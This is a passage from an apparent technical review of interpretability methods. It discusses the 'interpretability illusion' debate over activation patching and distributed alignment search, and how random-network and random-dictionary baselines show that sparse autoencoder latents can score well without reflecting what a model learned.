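The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. They measured how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 0% means no change and 100% means the preference disappears on average. They ran the same tests on a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

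| What the researchers patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect remained in both tests. These results come from sentences with new names, objects and templates, so ordinary testing on held-out examples did not expose the problem. Patches in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed its answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome also lost their effect in the same two tests.

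Makelov and colleagues recommend patching again without the disconnected part, and comparing how much real inputs vary along each part. They also advise seeking evidence beyond the change in the output, and searching in the residual stream, because a signal that passes between layers has to go through it.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the team behind DAS, disagreed. It applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), in which the changes to the second and third units cancel out, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect, so by this test the sound explanation is an illusion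 too.

The 20% figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues patch with it at that length. The same calculation for the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves 40% of its effect, so it scores better than the sound one. If the remainder is first stretched to length 1, as Wu and colleagues report that the original code does, the two directions become identical and both keep their full effect. Either way, the test cannot pick out the misleading direction in the toy network. Remainders can differ in more ways in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP layer has 768 dimensions instead of one, but the toy case shows that failing the test does not prove an illusion.

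Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they count 4% as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a task, so a partial shift from one of them matters. For a sentence on which the model has its average confidence, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds for the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A researcher who required the answer to flip would have rejected this direction despite that substantial change.

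Their objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could succeed simply by producing the one answer it was trained to give. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new sentences.

The deepest disagreement is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but regard them as facts about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues admit that the label depends on which parts of a network count as natural. Rotating the axes of the toy network makes the misleading direction take over the role of the sound one. They argue that doing this in a real model would mix layers that do different jobs. They also found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random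 numbers, which makes it hard to believe that the original direction reflects something the layer learned.

### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supports the warning but gives a different reason for it. The study compares each trained direction with patching the complete activations at the same place. The complete patch involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, a 46.7% effect from one direction and −8% from the whole layer would mean that the rest contributes about −55 percentage points.

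They found such excesses throughout six small models. At 4,630 places, patching the complete activations had no clear effect, even when the researchers also patched one other part of the sentence at the same layer. DAS found a direction with a clear effect at 4,300 of these places. Most of these effects were small, but a paper that reported only the trained directions would have credited the network with thousands of signals that it doesn't transmit there. When the researchers trained directions to match the effect of the complete patch, most of the excess disappeared. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so the search selects an extreme case even if the researcher reports every result.

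The comparison misses the toy illusion, because the misleading direction and the complete patch both change the output from x to x′. It also flags the residual-stream direction (140.7% against 123.6%), which Makelov and colleagues had good independent reasons to trust. A large excess is a reason to doubt that the network produces the whole effect, but a direction without one may still be the wrong one.

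Some researchers avoid the problem by not searching for large effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites the warning by Makelov and colleagues, patches only in the residual stream, and chooses directions that are as independent of one another as possible.

Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, later published *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with Grant, Han and colleagues (2025). They show that common interventions often put a network into states it does not reach on real inputs. They call this departure harmless if it does not affect the computation in question, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. In the toy network, the patched state (3, 2, 1) never occurs naturally, but it gives the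 same output as the natural state (5, 0, 5). The patch is therefore good evidence that the direction can control the output, but no evidence that the network normally uses it to do so.

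## Whether random samples and scores are enough

Interventions take effort, so researchers seldom run them on every latent in a dictionary. To describe the typical latent, they usually draw a random sample, have a language model score each latent, and report the average. Random sampling prevents them from hand-picking attractive latents. But a high average score might not mean that the SAE has found anything the model learned. Several groups have tested this by applying the same procedure to networks and dictionaries with random parts.

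### How the scoring works

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a common version of the procedure:

1. A language model writes an explanation from the latent's top-activating examples.
2. They give the explanation to a language model that acts as a judge, along with examples to classify. In "fuzzing", each example has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the latent. In "detection", nothing is marked, and the judge decides whether the example contains an activating token at all.
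3. They compare the judge's answers with the latent's real activations.

They summarise the comparison as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the judge's confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for three correctly marked examples, and 0.6 and 0.2 for two wrongly marked ones. The correct example ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

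Other researchers change the last two steps. Korznikov and colleagues give the judge 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, and report the share it classifies correctly. Bricken and colleagues have the judge predict how strongly the latent activates on each of 540 tokens, then calculate how well the predicted order matches the real one.

In every version, a latent scores well if a short description is enough to predict where it is active. The score does not depend on what the model does with the latent, or on whether training had any effect on it. A latent that is active on every instance of the word "papers" and nowhere else can get an excellent score.

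### The ratings in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any score, so they began with a blind rating. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons on a scale that runs to 14. The points reflect how confident the rater is in an interpretation, how specific it is, and how well it fits both the tokens that activate the latent and the next tokens it makes more likely.

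The team had relied too much on top-activating examples in earlier work. To avoid repeating this, they divided each latent's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

This is a much better sample than a gallery of top examples, though it has limits. The only rater was also an author. Sampling evenly by strength gives strong activations extra weight, because weak ones are usually far more common. The team left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were never or almost never active, so the results describe the other 89%.

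Automated scores agreed with the human ratings. In one test, a language model used each explanation to predict which tokens the latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. This test is unusual because it involves the latent's effect on the model's output, which is not used to train the SAE.

All of these results compare latents with neurons. To test whether the latents reflected the model or only its text, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but destroys their learned arrangement. Many of the new SAE's latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not interpret them. According to Heap and colleagues,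 the automated scores also separated the trained network from the random one. That was encouraging, but the network had only one layer.

### Random networks that score well

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised each model in three ways. One version had the model's weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters and leaves the model. They trained SAEs at several layers of each version and scored 100 random latents per SAE.

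They also built a control in which the model kept its trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the word "papers" had a different vector at each occurrence. As expected, latents from this control scored near chance. Latents from the randomised networks scored much closer to those from the trained model than to those from the control, and in the largest model the trained and randomised results overlapped.

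In the smallest model, the randomised versions did score lower. This fits the earlier result from a one-layer network, although the two studies also trained their SAEs on different parts of the model.

Random networks can score well because a token has the same vector each time it enters. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are already sparse combinations of some directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

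Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z has not, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments, random networks with a non-linear step also seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

In their examples, one such latent, from an untrained network, is active on "papers", whether abrasive papers or vehicle documents. Another, from layer 20 of a randomised network, is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model explained it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who read only that explanation would think the latent far more abstract than it is.

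To measure this difference, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the token entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

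The scores of individual latents show the difference more clearly. In the random networks, latents that were active on more kinds of tokens generally had worse explanations. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and high scores, which were active on many different words that one explanation covered. Researchers hope to find these latents, but averaging hides them because a "papers" latent counts just as much as one of them.

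Token entropy is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues calculate it from top-activating examples, so it misses weaker activations. It would also undervalue some learned latents. In one large dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing has an entropy near zero, even though it depends on the context as well as the token.

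Random networks also do not match trained ones on every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because rare words tend to go with rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

### Dictionaries with random parts

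Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Before doing this, they tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and added about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the data.

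In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers think TopK's strict limit of k active latents per input helped. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, one of the other designs, recovered 3 of the 3,200 and explained about 67% of the variance.

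In the realistic version, the SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, which partly explains the good reconstruction. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can score well on overall reconstruction while missing almost all the rare features.

The exact percentages may not carry over to real models, because the artificial space is crowded. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Less overlap should make features easier to tell apart, but real features are correlated, which the researchers expect to make recovery harder.

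They used three baselines for real activations. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions. The *frozen decoder* baseline has random directions that never change. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the *frozen encoder*, random weights largely determine when each latent is active, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

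They compared the baselines with ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability and on two tests closer to the useful tasks Casper asked for. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The editing score is the average of the success rates at changing the target fact and at leaving the others alone.

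For BatchTopK SAEs in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90, using 200 random latents from each. The paper's abstract says the baselines "match" trained SAEs, and cites 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the other two figures from the soft-frozen decoder, so the abstract is comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline scored best on each test.

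An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the target and succeed completely at leaving the rest alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

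The soft-frozen decoder, which did best overall, is also far from random. A direction d that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to r and all three have length 1. The squared length of d is 0.64 + 0.36, so training can determine up to 36% of it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. That rules out close matches, but u can point towards a real feature. The direction's similarity to that feature would then be about 0.6, nearly 30 times the typical value for two random directions.

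A stricter version of the baseline supports their argument better. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, training could determine at most about 10% of the squared length. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. Evidently, directions don't have to be close to the model's real features to get a good editing score.

Interpretability scores and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both baselines with a restricted decoder still train the encoder fully, so they can learn a lot in the part that these tests measure. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Even those latents respond to a trained model's activations, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that random directions in such activations can look meaningful.

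Probing is also weak because, with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will almost certainly match a property by accident. This is Casper's N × p problem again. Korznikov and colleagues therefore have a good case that high scores are not enough. They have not shown that training an SAE achieves nothing, and they say their results are not a verdict against SAEs.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

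Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. They cite similar results on random networks for saliency maps, SAEs and circuit-finding methods.

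The dead salmon comparison fits the correlations better than the classifier. At that threshold, one test in 20 will pass even if there is nothing to find. But a random network carries information about its input, whereas a dead salmon carries none about the photographs. The classifier probably detected real traces of the words in the reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned sentiment, and correcting for the number of tests would not fix that.

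Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every method on a randomised copy of the network. For classifiers like this one, they report that the comparison removes some false discoveries and makes many effects much smaller. They still call this test "a very low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. Choosing between them requires comparing them with specific rival explanations.

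### Whether another dictionary has the same latents

An SAE may beat every random baseline and still learn different latents when retrained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the latents depend on the amount of training data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and compared each SAE with the one trained on the most data.

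Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens. Interpretability scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in some settings were higher with less. The latents changed much more. The researchers paired the latents of two dictionaries and counted a pair as a strict match if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches with the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a simpler design, it rose from 28% to 47%.

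Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run seemed to represent medical topics such as cancer, while the other seemed to represent mathematical expressions and code.

It is hard to judge whether 29% is low without knowing how many latents two full-sized runs would share. Ghosh and colleagues did not vary the random start, but they cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starts learned substantially different latents. More reassuringly, they also cite a result that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall within groups of directions that reappear. SAEs may learn the same region of activation space each time but divide it up differently.

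A random sample of 100 latents from one dictionary supports conclusions about that dictionary, but not necessarily about the model. Before claiming that the model itself has a certain feature, researchers should at least check that a similar latent appears in another run, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script.

### What a random baseline adds

Researchers can use a random sample to estimate how many latents in a dictionary are clear, and a random baseline to estimate how many would have been clear anyway. Suppose 40 of 50 latents from a trained network are clear, and 38 of 50 from a random one. The difference is only 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to 20. With 500 latents from each and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1 to 9. Estimating a difference therefore takes larger samples than estimating a single percentage. The right baseline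 also depends on which training researchers want to test. They can randomise the network to test whether its training produced the result, or freeze part of the SAE to test whether the SAE's training did.

These experiments support Olah and Jermyn's worry that a summary statistic may not measure what its inventors think it does. Ghosh and colleagues provide another example, in which someone who looked only at interpretability scores would have recommended a method that made reconstruction worse. They chose training activations to be as different from one another as possible, and the resulting interpretability scores beat those from random selection in 79% of comparisons.

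Checking one metric against another doesn't necessarily help. In its August 2024 update, Anthropic's team chose interpretability tests partly by whether their scores improved as the SAE's training loss fell. The researchers had a "strong prior" from earlier experiments that a lower loss means better latents. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data give some reason to doubt this, since an SAE could reconstruct the data well even when it had missed most features. Anthropic's team did warn that its tests measure only one notion of interpretability, and that small differences in the scores probably mean little.

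Looking at the latents was more informative in one important case. Bricken and colleagues noticed the single-token latents by browsing a shuffled network, more than a year before Heap and colleagues measured the same tendency with token entropy. But they noticed them because they had a random network to browse. Anyone who read 50 random latents from such a network without knowing their source would probably call the "papers" and "Stark" latents perfectly clear.
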